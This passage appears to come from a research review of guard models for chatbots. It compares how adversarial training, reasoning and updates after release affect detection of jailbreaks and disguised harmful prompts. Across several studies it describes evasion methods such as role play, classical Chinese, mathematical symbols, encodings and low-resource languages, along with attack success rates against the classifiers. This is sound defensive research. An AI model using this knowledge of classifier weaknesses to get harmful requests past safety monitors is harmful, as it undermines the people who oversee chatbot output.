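The training data consist of about 10,000 examples from five public datasets. Four cover harmful prompts or replies, with equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples from each. The fifth, OR-Bench, adds harmless prompts that chatbots often refuse by mistake, so flagging everything is a poor way to earn rewards.

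### RSafe on a dataset outside its training

The main test of robustness was WildGuardTest, a set of 1,689 prompts, 788 of them adversarial. The recall and false positive rates below are calculated from the published accuracy, F1 scores and numbers of prompts.

| Model | F1, plain prompts | F1, adversarial prompts | Recall, adversarial | False positive rate, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma (9B) | 0.595 | 0.314 | 19% | Under 1% |
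| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 0.872 | 0.609 | 47% | 6% |
| RSafe | 0.845 | 0.668 | 52% | 3% |
| RSafe with the test's own categories | 0.899 | 0.717 | 62% | 8% |

RSafe did better than Llama Guard 3 on adversarial prompts and worse on plain ones, and their overall F1 scores were the same. RSafe still missed almost half of the harmful adversarial prompts. The test included only 337 of those, so its 5-point lead in recall could be due to chance.

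RSafe was not trained on WildGuardTest, but its training data may have included the same types of attack. One of the training datasets, ToxicChat, contains some jailbreaks, and Zheng and colleagues did not check which types it shares with WildGuardTest.

The RSafe paper also presents WildGuardTest as a test of new categories of harm, giving one prompt about privacy and one about misinformation as examples. However, RSafe's standard list already includes "Privacy & PII" (personally identifiable information) and "Misinformation & Manipulation". The privacy prompt asks for Superman's home address. RSafe flagged it when given the test's own categories, which counts as correct because the test labels it harmful. Those categories may therefore help partly by matching the test's labelling conventions. They also raised the false positive rate on adversarial prompts from 3% to 8%.

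### What RSafe's ablations compare

Zheng and colleagues tested versions of RSafe without reinforcement learning and without reasoning on six standard datasets, but not on WildGuardTest. Two of the six, OpenAI Moderation and XSTest, contributed no training examples. The table gives F1 scores.

| Version | Average of four datasets used in training | OpenAI Moderation | XSTest replies |
|---|---|---|---|
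| No reinforcement learning | 0.761 | 0.758 | 0.374 |
| No reasoning | 0.758 | 0.780 | 0.474 |
| Full RSafe | 0.833 | 0.764 | 0.816 |

The full model was clearly better on familiar datasets, but the version without reasoning did best on OpenAI Moderation. The large gain on XSTest was useful, but it came almost entirely from fewer false positives rather than from recognising more harm. Reinforcement learning cut the share of wrong verdicts from 23% to 3%, while the share of replies that the model correctly flagged stayed at just under 7%.

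The version without reinforcement learning is the original Qwen model with RSafe's prompt, so it was not trained on the 10,000 labels. SFT on the same labels might have produced the same gain, but Zheng and colleagues did not train such a model. RSafe therefore shows that a model trained only with rewards can compete with established guard models, but not that rewards work better than SFT. Zheng and colleagues also do not explain whether the version without reasoning was still trained with reinforcement learning.

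### Copying a stronger model's reasoning

Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) compared training on reasoning with plain supervised fine-tuning (SFT) in *GuardReasoner*. They took 127,544 labelled examples from four public datasets and had GPT-4o write reasoning that led to each known label. They then fine-tuned Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on both the reasoning and the labels.

A second stage focuses on hard examples. The fine-tuned model answers each text several times, and the developers keep the texts that receive both right and wrong answers. They pair a right answer with a wrong one and use direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the right answer more likely relative to the wrong one. Texts with more wrong answers get more weight in training. Like GRPO, this method trains the model on its own mistakes, but it uses a fixed set of answers, about 15,000 pairs for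 the largest model, instead of generating new ones as the model changes.

The table shows the average F1 score, in per cent, for judging prompts, judging replies and recognising refusals.

| Training | 1B | 3B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels from one dataset | 74.3 | 73.6 | 78.9 |
| Labels from all four datasets | 74.7 | 72.7 | 67.5 |
| Reasoning and labels from all four | 81.0 | 81.9 | 83.3 |
| The same, then DPO on hard examples | 82.0 | 82.6 | 84.0 |

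Reasoning appears to add 16 points to the largest model's score, but there may have been a problem with how the label-only baseline was trained, because adding three more datasets of labels lowered that model's score by 11 points. DPO on hard examples added a point or less at every model size.

*Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026) repeated the comparison with the same 1-billion-parameter Llama model and data. Over three runs each, the model averaged 81.35 with reasoning and 81.42 with labels only. The label-only score is almost 7 points higher than the one in *GuardReasoner*, so a weak baseline probably explains most of the benefit that paper reported for reasoning at that size. A classifier with 395 million parameters, which reads the whole text at once and generates no text, scored 82.90.

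Na also had a reasoning model generate its reasoning again for the same inputs. The majority verdict changed on only about 5% of them, which suggests that the verdict was usually fixed before the model started writing. These results may not hold for larger models, which can reason better. Na warns that current benchmarks may be too easy for reasoning to improve scores.

*Safety Through Reasoning* (2025) also compared models with the same base model and datasets, but reached the opposite conclusion. Guard models trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning did better than models trained only on labels, especially on XSTest replies and OpenAI Moderation. The paper calls these two benchmarks "adversarial", but Liu, Gao and colleagues list both as containing no adversarial attacks. The result is therefore better evidence about borderline content than about evasion.

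GuardReasoner's results are also weak evidence about how it handles unseen attacks. WildGuard's training set supplied 68% of GuardReasoner's training examples, so WildGuardTest was not new to it. ToxicChat was not new to it either. The only other test set with adversarial prompts consists of chatbot replies from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests. On that set, the largest GuardReasoner model scored 85.5, Llama Guard 3 scored 85.1, and WildGuard, which does not write out any reasoning, scored 86.3. On plain prompts from OpenAI Moderation, GuardReasoner scored 72.0 and Llama Guard 3 scored 79.7.

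Liu, Gao and colleagues argue that some of the test labels are wrong. Three people used GuardReasoner's explanations to recheck its apparent errors, and the corrected labels raised its average score on prompts from 81.1 to 89.9. Llama Guard 3 gained less than a point. But the reviewers rechecked only cases that GuardReasoner appeared to get wrong, so the corrections were bound to favour it.

### Linking categories with logical rules

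*R²-Guard* (2024) describes a guard model that reasons with logical rules instead of written text. A classifier first estimates the probability of each category of harm. A probabilistic model then combines these estimates with rules that people specify to link the categories, such as "if a text encourages self-harm, it is unsafe".

One such model is a Markov logic network, which gives more weight to combinations that obey the rules. Suppose the classifier gives a text a 0.7 probability of encouraging self-harm but only a 0.4 probability of being unsafe overall. If the self-harm rule has a weight of 2, the network multiplies every combination by e² except the one that breaks the rule, "self-harm but safe". The new probability that the text is unsafe is

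0.4e² / (0.4e² + 0.3 × 0.6 × e² + 0.7 × 0.6) = 0.63.

At a threshold of 0.5, the system now flags a text that it would otherwise have passed. Rules like this can help when a disguise lowers the overall score but leaves clues in a related category. If the disguise lowers every score, no clues remain for the rules to use. People also have to define the categories and the links between them, which *R²-Guard* acknowledges as a limitation.

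Liu, Gao and colleagues compared GuardReasoner with R²-Guard's published results using the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises performance across all thresholds. On XSTest, GuardReasoner's largest model scored 94.1% and the better version of R²-Guard scored 88.2%. On BeaverTails, the scores were 91.1% and 83.0%, but GuardReasoner had been trained on other examples from that dataset. Neither test contains adversarial attacks, so the comparison does not show which kind of reasoning withstands evasion better.

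### Computation, labels or reinforcement learning

When a reasoning model trained with reinforcement learning outperforms a plain classifier, the improvement has at least three possible causes. The model does more computation on each input, because it writes hundreds of tokens before its verdict. It may have had better information in training, such as more labels or a stronger model's reasoning. Or the reinforcement learning itself may have helped, by letting the model learn from its own mistakes. The table shows which of these factors differ in each comparison.

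| Comparison | Computation per input | Labels and other information | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSafe and Llama Guard 3 | Differs | Differs | Differs |
| RSafe with and without reinforcement learning | Similar | Differs | Differs |
| Na's model with and without reasoning | Differs | Differs (GPT-4o's reasoning) | None |
| YuFeng-XGuard before and after GRPO | Similar | Same | Differs |

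The experiment in *YuFeng-XGuard* comes closest to isolating the effect of reinforcement learning, because GRPO reused the SFT data. The table shows F1 scores averaged over all eight groups of tests.

| Order of the answer | After SFT | After SFT and GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict first | 79.3 | 79.7 |
| Explanation first | 78.0 | 80.2 |

Explaining first lowered the average score by 1.4 points before GRPO and raised it by 0.5 points afterward. The largest gain was on prompts in many languages, where the explanation-first score rose from 74.2 to 79.3.

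Two weaknesses limit what this comparison shows about evasion. The GRPO version had more training overall, and the developers did not give the other version a matching amount of extra SFT. The training data may also have included attacks like those in the test, since the S-Eval dataset was a main source of that data and its attack prompts were part of the test.

Developers often use different data for supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning, which makes the effect of reinforcement learning harder to isolate. *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (2026) describes a guard model that flagged more harmless inputs after heavy SFT. When the harmless examples for GRPO resembled those from SFT, the model earned nearly perfect rewards in training but became less accurate on harmless test inputs. The developers therefore required GRPO to include some harmless datasets that were not used in SFT.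 If a model trained this way outperforms its SFT version, the improvement may come as much from the new data as from the rewards.

Reinforcement learning may still be worth using because it needs fewer labels. Liu and colleagues at Meta found that models trained only with reinforcement learning on a few hundred examples often matched or beat models trained with SFT on tens of thousands. They tested this on three of Meta's own moderation tasks, so the result doesn't show how well the models handle unseen attacks. But a platform that has found only a few hundred examples of a new disguise could still benefit.

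A better experiment would train four versions of one model on the same labels, using SFT and reinforcement learning, each with and without written reasoning. The SFT version with reasoning could learn from the model's own correct answers, so that no stronger model supplied extra information. To equalise computation, each SFT version could answer repeatedly until it had used as many tokens as its reinforcement learning counterpart, then take a majority vote. The developer would leave a whole type of evasion out of training, then compare the four versions' recall on it at the same false positive rate.

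Changing what SFT teaches could also improve robustness. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, argue that guard models trained to predict a label pick up shortcuts. They instead trained a model called LLaDA-Guard to reconstruct a text given its label. To classify a new text, it checks whether "harmful" or "harmless" explains the text better, roughly by comparing

log p(text | harmful) and log p(text | harmless).

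LLaDA-Guard had the best average rank on seven held-out benchmarks, ahead of ordinary classifiers built on stronger base models. This suggests that a different training objective can help a model handle new datasets, though these datasets may not contain new types of evasion.

### Latency and false positives

Written reasoning makes each verdict slower and requires more computation. The largest GuardReasoner model wrote an average of 260 tokens per query, compared with 17 for its label-only version, and the time per query rose from 14 to 36 milliseconds. The 36-millisecond figure is almost certainly an average over many queries running at once, since it would otherwise mean writing more than 7,000 tokens a second. A single user would probably wait more than a second. Na estimates that the 395-million-parameter classifier needs about a hundredth of the computation of a 1-billion-parameter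 reasoning model.

Reasoning can also make it harder to keep false positives low. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) reports that reasoning generally made models better overall at separating safe from unsafe text, but that models without it did better at false positive rates below 1%. In one example, a model grew more confident that a harmless text was unsafe as it reasoned. Such extreme scores make the threshold less useful, as they did at Meta. Na also found that the small classifier kept far more recall than the reasoning model at a strict false positive rate.

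This matters most on large platforms, where nearly all posts are harmless. An operator could save money by running a fast classifier on every post and sending only uncertain cases to a reasoning model. But an unfamiliar disguise may cause the fast classifier to label a harmful post safe with high confidence, and the post would never reach the reasoning model.

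## Experiments with an attacker that keeps changing

A guard model usually stops learning when its developer releases it, while attackers keep finding new ways to evade it. Some developers try to prepare for this by training the model against an automated attacker that changes along with it. Others update the model after release, whenever a new kind of attack appears. Experiments with either approach can show how well a model handles a type of evasion it hasn't yet trained on.

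### How DARWIN-Guard trains

DARWIN-Guard, the guard model in *DARWIN* (July 2026), starts as the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard and goes through 20 rounds of training. In each round, an automated attacker takes a batch of harmful and harmless prompts and rewrites each one until the guard model misjudges it, either by passing a harmful prompt or by flagging a harmless one. After 20 failed attempts on a prompt, the attacker stops and the developers keep its last rewrite.

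Another language model, Gemma 4, then discards any rewrite that changes the original request or should have a different label. The guard model trains on the originals and the remaining rewrites, each labeled the same as its original. The attacker then begins attacking the updated model.

The training loss has one term for the disguised prompts and one for the originals:

L(θ) = E[CE(G(x′), y)] + λ·E[CE(G(x), y)].

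Here x is the original prompt, x′ its rewrite, y the correct label and G the guard model with parameters θ. CE is the cross-entropy, the same measure of error as in SFT. The developers set λ to 1, so both terms count equally. As in SFT, the prompts that the model misclassifies add the most to the loss, so the rewrites it gets wrong have the most influence on training. If the model later began to misclassify the original prompts too, the second term would grow and training would push the model back toward classifying them correctly.

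This approximates the two-level objective of Mądry and colleagues, since the attacker stops at the first rewrite that fools the model instead of looking for the worst one. The loss covers only the safety label, so a long explanation cannot outweigh the label as it can in Yuvion's fine-tuning.

Each round has only 500 examples, made up of 25 disguised harmful prompts, 225 disguised harmless ones, and the undisguised original of each. Over 20 rounds, the guard model therefore trains on 500 disguised harmful prompts, few enough for Jian and colleagues' five moderators to check in a day. The harmless prompts come from OR-Bench, a collection of requests that chatbots often refuse by mistake. The model trains on disguised versions of them so that it doesn't learn to treat disguise alone as a sign of harm.

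The attacker also changes, starting with 50 ways of disguising a prompt and ending with 200, some collected from public sources and some derived from earlier ones. The guard model's verdicts influence which disguises the attacker develops and which it tries next. With 200 disguises and 500 disguised harmful prompts, the guard model probably saw most disguises only a few times, which seems too few to learn to decode each one separately. It may instead have learned to apply knowledge it already had.

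The attacker adds a new disguise to its collection only if it works at least 80% of the time against a small chatbot with 7 billion parameters. This rule excludes disguises that only a larger chatbot can decode, which are a concern for a company that uses a small guard model to protect a much larger chatbot.

### What the changing attacker adds

The developers trained four other versions with the same budget and number of examples. The table shows the average unsafe recall over nine public sets of harmful prompts.

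| Version | Average unsafe recall |
|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard before this training | 84.7% |
| Fixed dataset, written in advance with 200 disguises | 89.6% |
| Fixed attacker with 100 disguises, run on the current guard model | 90.3% |
| Fixed attacker with 200 disguises, run on the current guard model | 92.5% |
| Growing attacker, without feedback from the current guard model | 91.7% |
| Full loop | 95.0% |

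The fixed dataset raised recall by 4.9 points without a changing attacker, almost half of the total gain. Creating new rewrites against the current model, with the same number of disguises, added another 2.9 points, and the full loop added 2.5 more.

The feedback seems to explain more of that last step than the growing collection of disguises does. Feedback improved the result by 3.3 points, perhaps because it directs the attacker towards the guard model's current weaknesses. Without it, the growing attacker did slightly worse than the fixed attacker with 200 disguises. But the developers list only one random seed for training, and a second run could change the order of versions that are a point or two apart.

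The average gain also depends heavily on one test set, S-Eval, where recall rose from 52.0% with Qwen3Guard to 90.0% with DARWIN-Guard. That accounts for about 40% of the total gain. Over the other eight sets, the average gain was 6.8 points instead of 10.3. One of the larger gains was on JailbreakHub, a collection of jailbreaks that people had shared online, where recall rose from 80.4% to 95.2%. Qwen3Guard already caught more than 98% of the prompts in HarmBench and StrongREJECT, which left little room for improvement.

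### Attack families kept out of training

None of those nine test sets separates new types of evasion from familiar ones, so the developers kept whole families of attacks out of training and tested the guard model on them at several stages.

The developers defined a family of attacks by how the attack works rather than by its wording. For every version they compared, they excluded the chosen families from both the attacker's development and the guard model's training. The test used 30 disguises from these families and 100 harmful requests that were also absent from training. The developers then removed near-duplicates of the training material, using a similarity measure and a manual check. This comes much closer to testing unseen attacks than a new dataset does.

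The guard model missed 54% of the held-out attacks when the attacker had 50 disguises, but only 26% once the attacker had 200. The final miss rate was 38% without feedback from the guard model, and 49% when the collection was fixed at 50 disguises.

More training on the same 50 disguises therefore seems to have helped little against new ones, whereas training on a wider range helped a good deal. Rosenfeld and colleagues' theorem suggests the same pattern for simpler models, in which new environments help more than extra data from old ones. The developers did not include the version with a fixed set of 200 disguises in this test, so it is unclear whether the disguises had to be added gradually or whether having all 200 from the start would have worked as well.

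Thirty disguises is a small sample. If each one either always worked or never did, 26% would be about 8 disguises and 38% about 11. A different choice of held-out families could easily change a gap of three disguises. The fall from 54% to 26%, or from about 16 disguises to 8, is harder to attribute to that choice.

The underlying model, Qwen3Guard, had already been through its own safety training, so the held-out attacks may also not have been new to it. The developers say that "unseen" refers only to their own pipeline. Still, more than half of the attacks worked at the first stage, so any earlier exposure had not been enough to block most of them.

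A more serious gap is that the test contains no harmless prompts in the same 30 disguises. A guard model that had learned to flag anything oddly written would also have let fewer of these attacks through. Training on disguised harmless prompts makes this less likely, but those prompts used only familiar disguises.

The attacker wrote the held-out attacks once and did not revise them after a rejection. In a separate test on HarmBench, the developers ran saved versions of the attacker against saved versions of the guard model, with up to 60 queries per item. The attacker with 150 disguises beat the guard model from the 50-disguise stage on 84% of items. Later guard models resisted earlier attackers better, so later training had not erased earlier gains, but new attacks still exposed weaknesses.

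These adaptive tests of DARWIN-Guard used versions of the attacker it had trained with, so another attacker might find different weaknesses. Two earlier projects, LSA and MAGIC, each trained a chatbot against a changing attacker developed in the same project, but DARWIN's attacker succeeded against the released chatbots on 92% to 100% of test items. The final version of DARWIN's attacker also got past YuFeng-XGuard, which had not trained against it, on 99.2% of HarmBench items within 60 queries.

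ZJU-Safety's model page, *DARWIN-Guard*, describes the released model as a classifier of the user's latest request, so the results may not apply to disguised posts or to attacks spread over several messages.

### The cost in false positives

DARWIN's developers measured the effect of the harmless training prompts by removing first the disguised ones and then all of them. The table shows the share of harmless test prompts that each version let through. PIQA contains questions about everyday physical tasks, and JBB-Benign contains harmless requests that a guard model might mistake for harmful ones.

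| Training data | PIQA | JBB-Benign |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 98.8% | 80.0% |
| No disguised harmless prompts | 81.5% | 59.0% |
| No harmless prompts at all | 58.2% | 25.0% |

Both reduced versions caught more harmful prompts than the full one. A developer who looked only at attack results would therefore have preferred them.

The last row is not very surprising, because a model trained only on harmful prompts can classify them all correctly by flagging everything. The middle row is more informative because that version still trained on plainly worded harmless prompts, yet it flagged 18.5% of the PIQA questions, which are not disguised. The developers put each question and its possible answers in a single prompt, and the model may have flagged this format because it had learned to associate unusual formats with harm. It may also have become more likely to flag prompts of any kind.

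The full version flagged 1.2% of the PIQA questions, so leaving out the disguised harmless prompts made wrong flags about 15 times as common.

The full version also wrongly flagged one in five JBB-Benign prompts, while YuFeng-XGuard flagged 41%. DARWIN-Guard passed 97.6% of the safe prompts in XSTest, and YuFeng-XGuard passed 94.0%. All of these prompts were in their original wording, so the results do not measure the false positive rate on disguised harmless text.

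### Detecting unfamiliar attacks after release

Someone will eventually use a disguise that was not among the training attacks, however varied those were. In *AdaptiveGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) developed a guard model designed to detect such attacks and learn from them after release. They worked with Transurban, a toll-road company that had built a customer service chatbot. Their model is small, with 137 million parameters, and is based on GPT-2, an old language model.

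The model compares each new prompt with the ones it trained on. It turns the prompt x into a list of numbers f(x) and measures the distance to the average safe prompt and the average unsafe prompt:

d_c(x) = √[(f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c)],

where μ_c is the average for class c (safe or unsafe) and Σ records how much the training prompts normally vary in each direction. If x is far from both averages, the model treats it as unfamiliar. The best results came from a threshold that only 1% of the training prompts exceeded.

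With this threshold, the detector classified 95.5% of 1,050 attacks of ten types as unfamiliar, with a precision of 96.8%. Those figures imply about 33 false alarms on the 954 ordinary prompts in the test, or 3.5%. If only one prompt in 100 were an attack, the detector would raise between three and four false alarms for each attack it found. The developers had also helped the detector by giving it 17,176 jailbreak prompts from another collection as examples of unfamiliar text, and some of those may resemble the test attacks.

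Yang and colleagues then measured how fast the guard model learned each type of attack. They updated it on one detected attack at a time and tested it on 50 other attacks of the same type. The updates used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which trains a small number of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. The model reached its best detection rate after a median of two updates (range 2 to 38). Versions of Llama Guard needed a median of four (range 4 to 44).

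Two examples are very few for learning to decode a disguised request. The model improved fastest on attacks that put different requests inside the same fixed text, and it may have learned only to recognise that text. It improved more slowly on attacks that encoded the request or translated it into a less common language, which left less wording the same between examples. The tests did not include harmless requests disguised in the same ways, which would have shown whether the model's decisions depended on the request at all.

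### Forgetting and over-flagging

A model can lose old skills when it trains only on new examples, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Yang and colleagues tested for this with the 954 ordinary prompts, 640 of them unsafe. AdaptiveGuard's F1 score stayed at about 85%, moving by no more than 0.4 points during the updates. The larger Llama Guard model ended at 80%. When the developers updated all of AdaptiveGuard's parameters instead of using LoRA, it caught every new attack, but its F1 score on ordinary prompts was 80%.

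The 80% figure may mean that the model had learned to flag every prompt, which would be worse than mild forgetting. If the figure is the usual F1 score for unsafe prompts, a model that flagged all 954 prompts would score 80.3%. The updates contained only attacks, so a model could fit them by flagging everything. Such a model would be expected to detect every new attack and have an F1 score of about 80%.

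AdaptiveGuard's own score of 85.2% is also hard to interpret without a false positive rate. A model that catches 80% of the unsafe prompts and wrongly flags 16% of the safe ones would get this score, but so would one that catches 90% and wrongly flags 43%.

The developers also updated a single model on all ten types of attack in turn. The model caught every test attack when it trained on all the examples, and 98% on average when training on each type stopped early. However, they tested it on each type right after updating it on that type, so these scores do not show whether it still caught the first type after learning the tenth.

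On a live service, the operator must also decide how to label the prompts the detector finds. Yang and colleagues used only real attacks for the updates. If an operator automatically labelled every unfamiliar prompt as unsafe, most of the updates would teach the model to flag harmless users who write in unusual ways.

### Six rounds on a live service

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a 1.7-billion-parameter guard model that the security company Sangfor has updated repeatedly since April 2026. Staff confirm each new threat and collect at least 30 examples, which takes them about two hours. Language models then write and check about 4,000 training examples, half of them harmless. A full update takes 16 hours, or 24 with an added round of GRPO, compared with 40 to 90 hours when staff did the work by hand.

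The company deals with forgetting by training each new model from the same base model, using the data kept from every earlier round. It can also discard a bad update without affecting the next one.

The six threats entered training one at a time, so the results show how the model did on each threat before and after the round that added it. Three of the threats are disguises and three are new kinds of harmful content. The table gives F1 scores on test sets drawn mainly from live traffic.

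| Threat, in order of training | Original model | Just before its own round | Just after | After all six rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical Chinese (disguise) | 72.7 | 72.7 | 96.7 | 96.2 |
| Misinformation about territory | 21.6 | 24.6 | 99.0 | 99.1 |
| Misinformation causing physical harm | 61.0 | 70.0 | 99.2 | 99.2 |
| Help with gambling | 52.4 | 60.0 | 98.6 | 98.2 |
| Role play (disguise) | 84.1 | 87.3 | 98.4 | 97.9 |
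| Mathematical symbols (disguise) | 58.0 | 68.7 | 97.0 | 97.0 |

The last two columns suggest little forgetting, since no score fell by more than about half a point. The average over six general safety benchmarks rose from 85.3 to 86.8.

The results in the second and third columns are much less encouraging for unseen attacks. Five rounds of training on other attacks raised the score on the mathematical-symbol disguise by less than 11 points, and one round of training on that disguise then raised it by 28 points. Four rounds of training on other attacks raised the score on role play by only 3 points.

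DARWIN's held-out test gave a more hopeful result, perhaps because its training data was more varied. Sangfor's model had trained on only two new disguises before it reached mathematical symbols, whereas DARWIN-Guard had trained against up to 200. DARWIN-Guard is also almost five times as large, which may help it decode new disguises. The two studies used different measures, so the sizes of their gains are not directly comparable.

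New attackers were less of a problem than new types of attack. Ming and colleagues also tested the final model on versions of the three disguises that they reproduced from other researchers' published attacks, and it scored 94.0 for classical Chinese, 97.1 for role play and 92.4 for mathematical symbols.

In the role-play round, adding GRPO raised the model's scores on all five threats it had trained on by then, including role play, which rose from 93.5 to 98.4. The score on mathematical symbols, which were not yet in the training data, fell from 73.2 to 68.7. This is one comparison on one model, but it shows that better results on known attacks can come with worse results on a new one.

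### False positives on real traffic

Ming and colleagues report recall and false positives separately for two of the threats. The table also includes a version trained only on the new examples that the current model misclassified or classified with low confidence.

| Threat and model | Unsafe recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gambling: original model | 42.6% | 17.8% |
| Gambling: difficult examples only | 89.9% | 8.8% |
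| Gambling: difficult and some easy examples | 98.9% | 1.5% |
| Role play: original model | 97.4% | 66.9% |
| Role play: difficult examples only | 89.4% | 3.1% |
| Role play: difficult and some easy examples | 97.7% | 1.7% |

The original model caught almost all of the harmful role play but also flagged two thirds of the harmless role play. Training on the new disguise mainly taught it to flag less of the harmless role play.

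Training only on difficult examples gave lower recall and more false positives than training on a mixture. Developers who feed a model's failures back into training may therefore need to include some examples it classified correctly. DARWIN's loop does this by keeping the original prompts and the rewrites that failed to fool the model.

### Attacks that the loop misses

Ming and colleagues also ran AdaptiveGuard on their six threats. Its detector marked none of the examples of the two kinds of misinformation as unfamiliar. These read like ordinary text. The model therefore never updated on them, and its F1 scores there were 18.8 and 70.1. On the other four threats, the detector marked only 20% to 60% of the examples as unfamiliar, compared with 95.5% in Yang and colleagues' test. A gambling advert that uses everyday words with a second meaning might escape the detector in the same way, though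 neither team tested that.

Sangfor's system looks for new content by measuring how far a conversation is in meaning from its nearest neighbours in the training data. It alerts staff only when at least 30 such conversations form a group. This avoids reacting to every odd message, but a rare attack could go unnoticed for a long time. The company relies on people to collect new disguises from customers, internal tests, research papers and online forums.

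Between April and June 2026, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats without handing them to staff. The exception was an attack in a language with little online text. The language models that write the training examples are weak in such languages, and two attempts failed. A guard model is also likely to be weak in these languages.

Alibaba's team describes a similar cycle in *Yuvion LLM*. It draws on operators' corrections, later quality checks and signs of changing violations. The developers study each failure and decide whether the model needs new background knowledge, more training against evasion or more practice with tools. They say using successful evasions in GRPO makes each version "strictly harder to evade".

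The paper's main text reports scores only for the finished models, so it has no round-by-round results to support that claim. Sangfor's results are a reason to doubt it, because its model's score on mathematical symbols fell from 58.0 to 57.4 after the first update, which taught the model to handle classical Chinese.

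## Tests with human attackers

Automated attackers can produce rewrites quickly, but they mostly build on disguises their developers already know. People can use slang, inside jokes and guesses about how a model works. Since at least 2019, researchers have asked people to get harmful text past a classifier, trained the classifier on their successes, and then let them try again. People write each round's attacks after the classifier's training has ended, so the attacks are new to it, but they may still use familiar types of evasion.

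### Build it, break it, fix it

*Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety* (Dinan, Humeau and colleagues, 2019) describes an early experiment from Facebook. The researchers trained a classifier on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, then asked crowdworkers to write offensive messages that it would label as safe. Workers could earn up to five points, with two tries at each point, and saw how the classifier labeled their message after every try. The researchers collected 1,000 successful messages, retrained the classifier on them, and repeated the process twice. In the later rounds, a message had to get past both the original classifier and the newest one.

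The workers' average score fell from 4.56 in the first round to 2.56 in the second and 1.6 in the third. Each success took about 1.3 messages at first and 5.5 by the end.

The researchers also collected 3,000 offensive messages from workers who were not trying to fool a classifier. A classifier trained on all 3,000 caught only 8 of 100 attacks from the third round. A classifier trained on just the 1,000 first-round attacks caught 22, although its training data included nothing from the later rounds either. Messages written to fool a classifier were therefore much better training data than ordinary offensive messages. But even after training on all three rounds, the classifier caught only half of the third-round test attacks, compared with 86% of those from the first round.

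This training also made the classifier flag more harmless text. On ordinary Wikipedia comments, its precision fell from 85% to 71%, and its false positive rate rose from about 1.5% to almost 4%. The researchers had added harmless messages from friendly chats between strangers, but none written to look offensive.

The researchers then tried a new type of attack, in which workers continued an existing conversation, so a message that was harmless alone could be offensive in context. The workers' average score against the latest classifier rose from 1.6 to 2.89. The classifier classified each message without its context, so this is not a pure test of an unseen attack. When the researchers trained new classifiers on these attacks, the best one had an F1 score of 66.4 with the conversation and 59.0 without it.

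### Four rounds of hate speech

For *Learning from the Worst* (Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues, 2020), 20 trained annotators wrote 41,255 entries in four rounds. From the second round on, half of the entries were edited versions of others, changed just enough to reverse the label. For example, an annotator might change the target of an insult from an ethnic group to the local council. The two versions share most of their wording, so the model cannot distinguish them by style.

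The table shows how each model did against the annotators and on test sets from the first and last rounds. Higher macro F1 scores are better.

| Training data | New entries that fooled the model | Macro F1, round 1 | Macro F1, round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public datasets | 54.7% | 44.8 | 60.9 |
| The same, plus round 1 | 34.3% | 90.2 | 60.9 |
| The same, plus round 2 | 27.8% | 91.4 | 74.8 |
| The same, plus round 3 | 27.7% | 92.0 | 76.0 |

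None of these models trained on round 4, so the last column shows how well their training carried over to later attacks. Training on round 1 doubled the score on that round's test set but did not improve the round 4 score. Adding round 2 raised the round 4 score by 14 points. Round 2 was the first to include edited pairs and the first in which annotators worked from a list of known weaknesses in hate speech classifiers. The researchers also repeated its examples 100 times in the training data. Without the repetition, adding round 2 still raised the score by 8 points, but the paper does not separate the effect of the pairs from that of the list.

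The share of entries that fooled the model barely changed between the last two rounds. The model may still have been improving, because the annotators were also becoming more skilled.

Accuracy on HateCheck, a separate set of 3,728 test sentences, rose from 60% to 95% over the four models. Vidgen and colleagues warn that HateCheck tests some of the weaknesses on the annotators' list, so it was not fully independent of the training data.

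Human attackers can also be repetitive. Some annotators reused the same sentence pattern with small changes until the researchers banned the practice. The model did well on test entries by people who had also written training entries, but its performance "dropped substantially" on entries by other people. The researchers therefore took about half of each final test set from new annotators.

### Measuring attackers' time

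When attackers succeed less often from one round to the next, the model may have improved, or the attackers may have changed. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022), Ziegler, Nix and colleagues controlled for changes in the attackers by randomly assigning contractors each day to one of four classifiers, without telling them which. The classifiers had to detect whether the next sentence of a story described an injury to a character. The attackers' task resembled evading content moderation, since they had to describe an injury that the classifier would miss.

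The first of three training rounds added 1,492 attacks that people wrote unaided. The second added 12,514 machine-written paraphrases of such attacks, and the third added 4,904 attacks that people wrote with a software tool. Contractors with the tool took an average of 13 minutes to find a failure in the original classifier and 26 minutes in the final one. Without the tool, the time rose from 20 to 44 minutes. The improvement was modest, since a contractor with the tool could still find about 18 failures in an eight-hour day, down from 37.

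The final classifier resisted attacks written against earlier versions. Attacks written against the final classifier worked nearly as well on the earlier ones, so most of its remaining weaknesses were already present in those versions. Its training also included the same types of attack, written both with and without the tool. It may have learned to recognise the contractors' habits as well as the injuries.

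Training had almost no effect on the classifier's performance on ordinary stories. The original and final classifiers each missed 2 of 2,447 injuries, and both flagged about a quarter of harmless sentences. The researchers had set a very low threshold for flagging because a story generator can replace a rejected sentence with another. That threshold would not suit a social network, which cannot replace its users' posts.

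The attackers' skill mattered too. The contractors mostly found borderline cases, but the researchers used the same tool to find injuries the classifier missed that were more blatant. Testing with only the contractors would have made the classifier look safer than it was.

### Training data from a constitution

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers check users' questions to its chatbot Claude and Claude's answers. Language models write many of the training examples, and human attackers mainly test the trained classifiers. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) started with a "constitution" that lists forbidden and permitted kinds of content. For chemical weapons, it forbids content about acquiring restricted chemicals but permits explanations of high-school chemistry.

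A language model without safety training writes requests covering both lists, along with harmful and harmless answers to each. Another model removes any refusals. The developers then vary the wording while keeping the meaning, for instance by translating the text, paraphrasing it or putting it in the style of a known jailbreak. They can combine these steps, so one request can produce many training examples. They also have a language model write new attacks based on descriptions of known ones.

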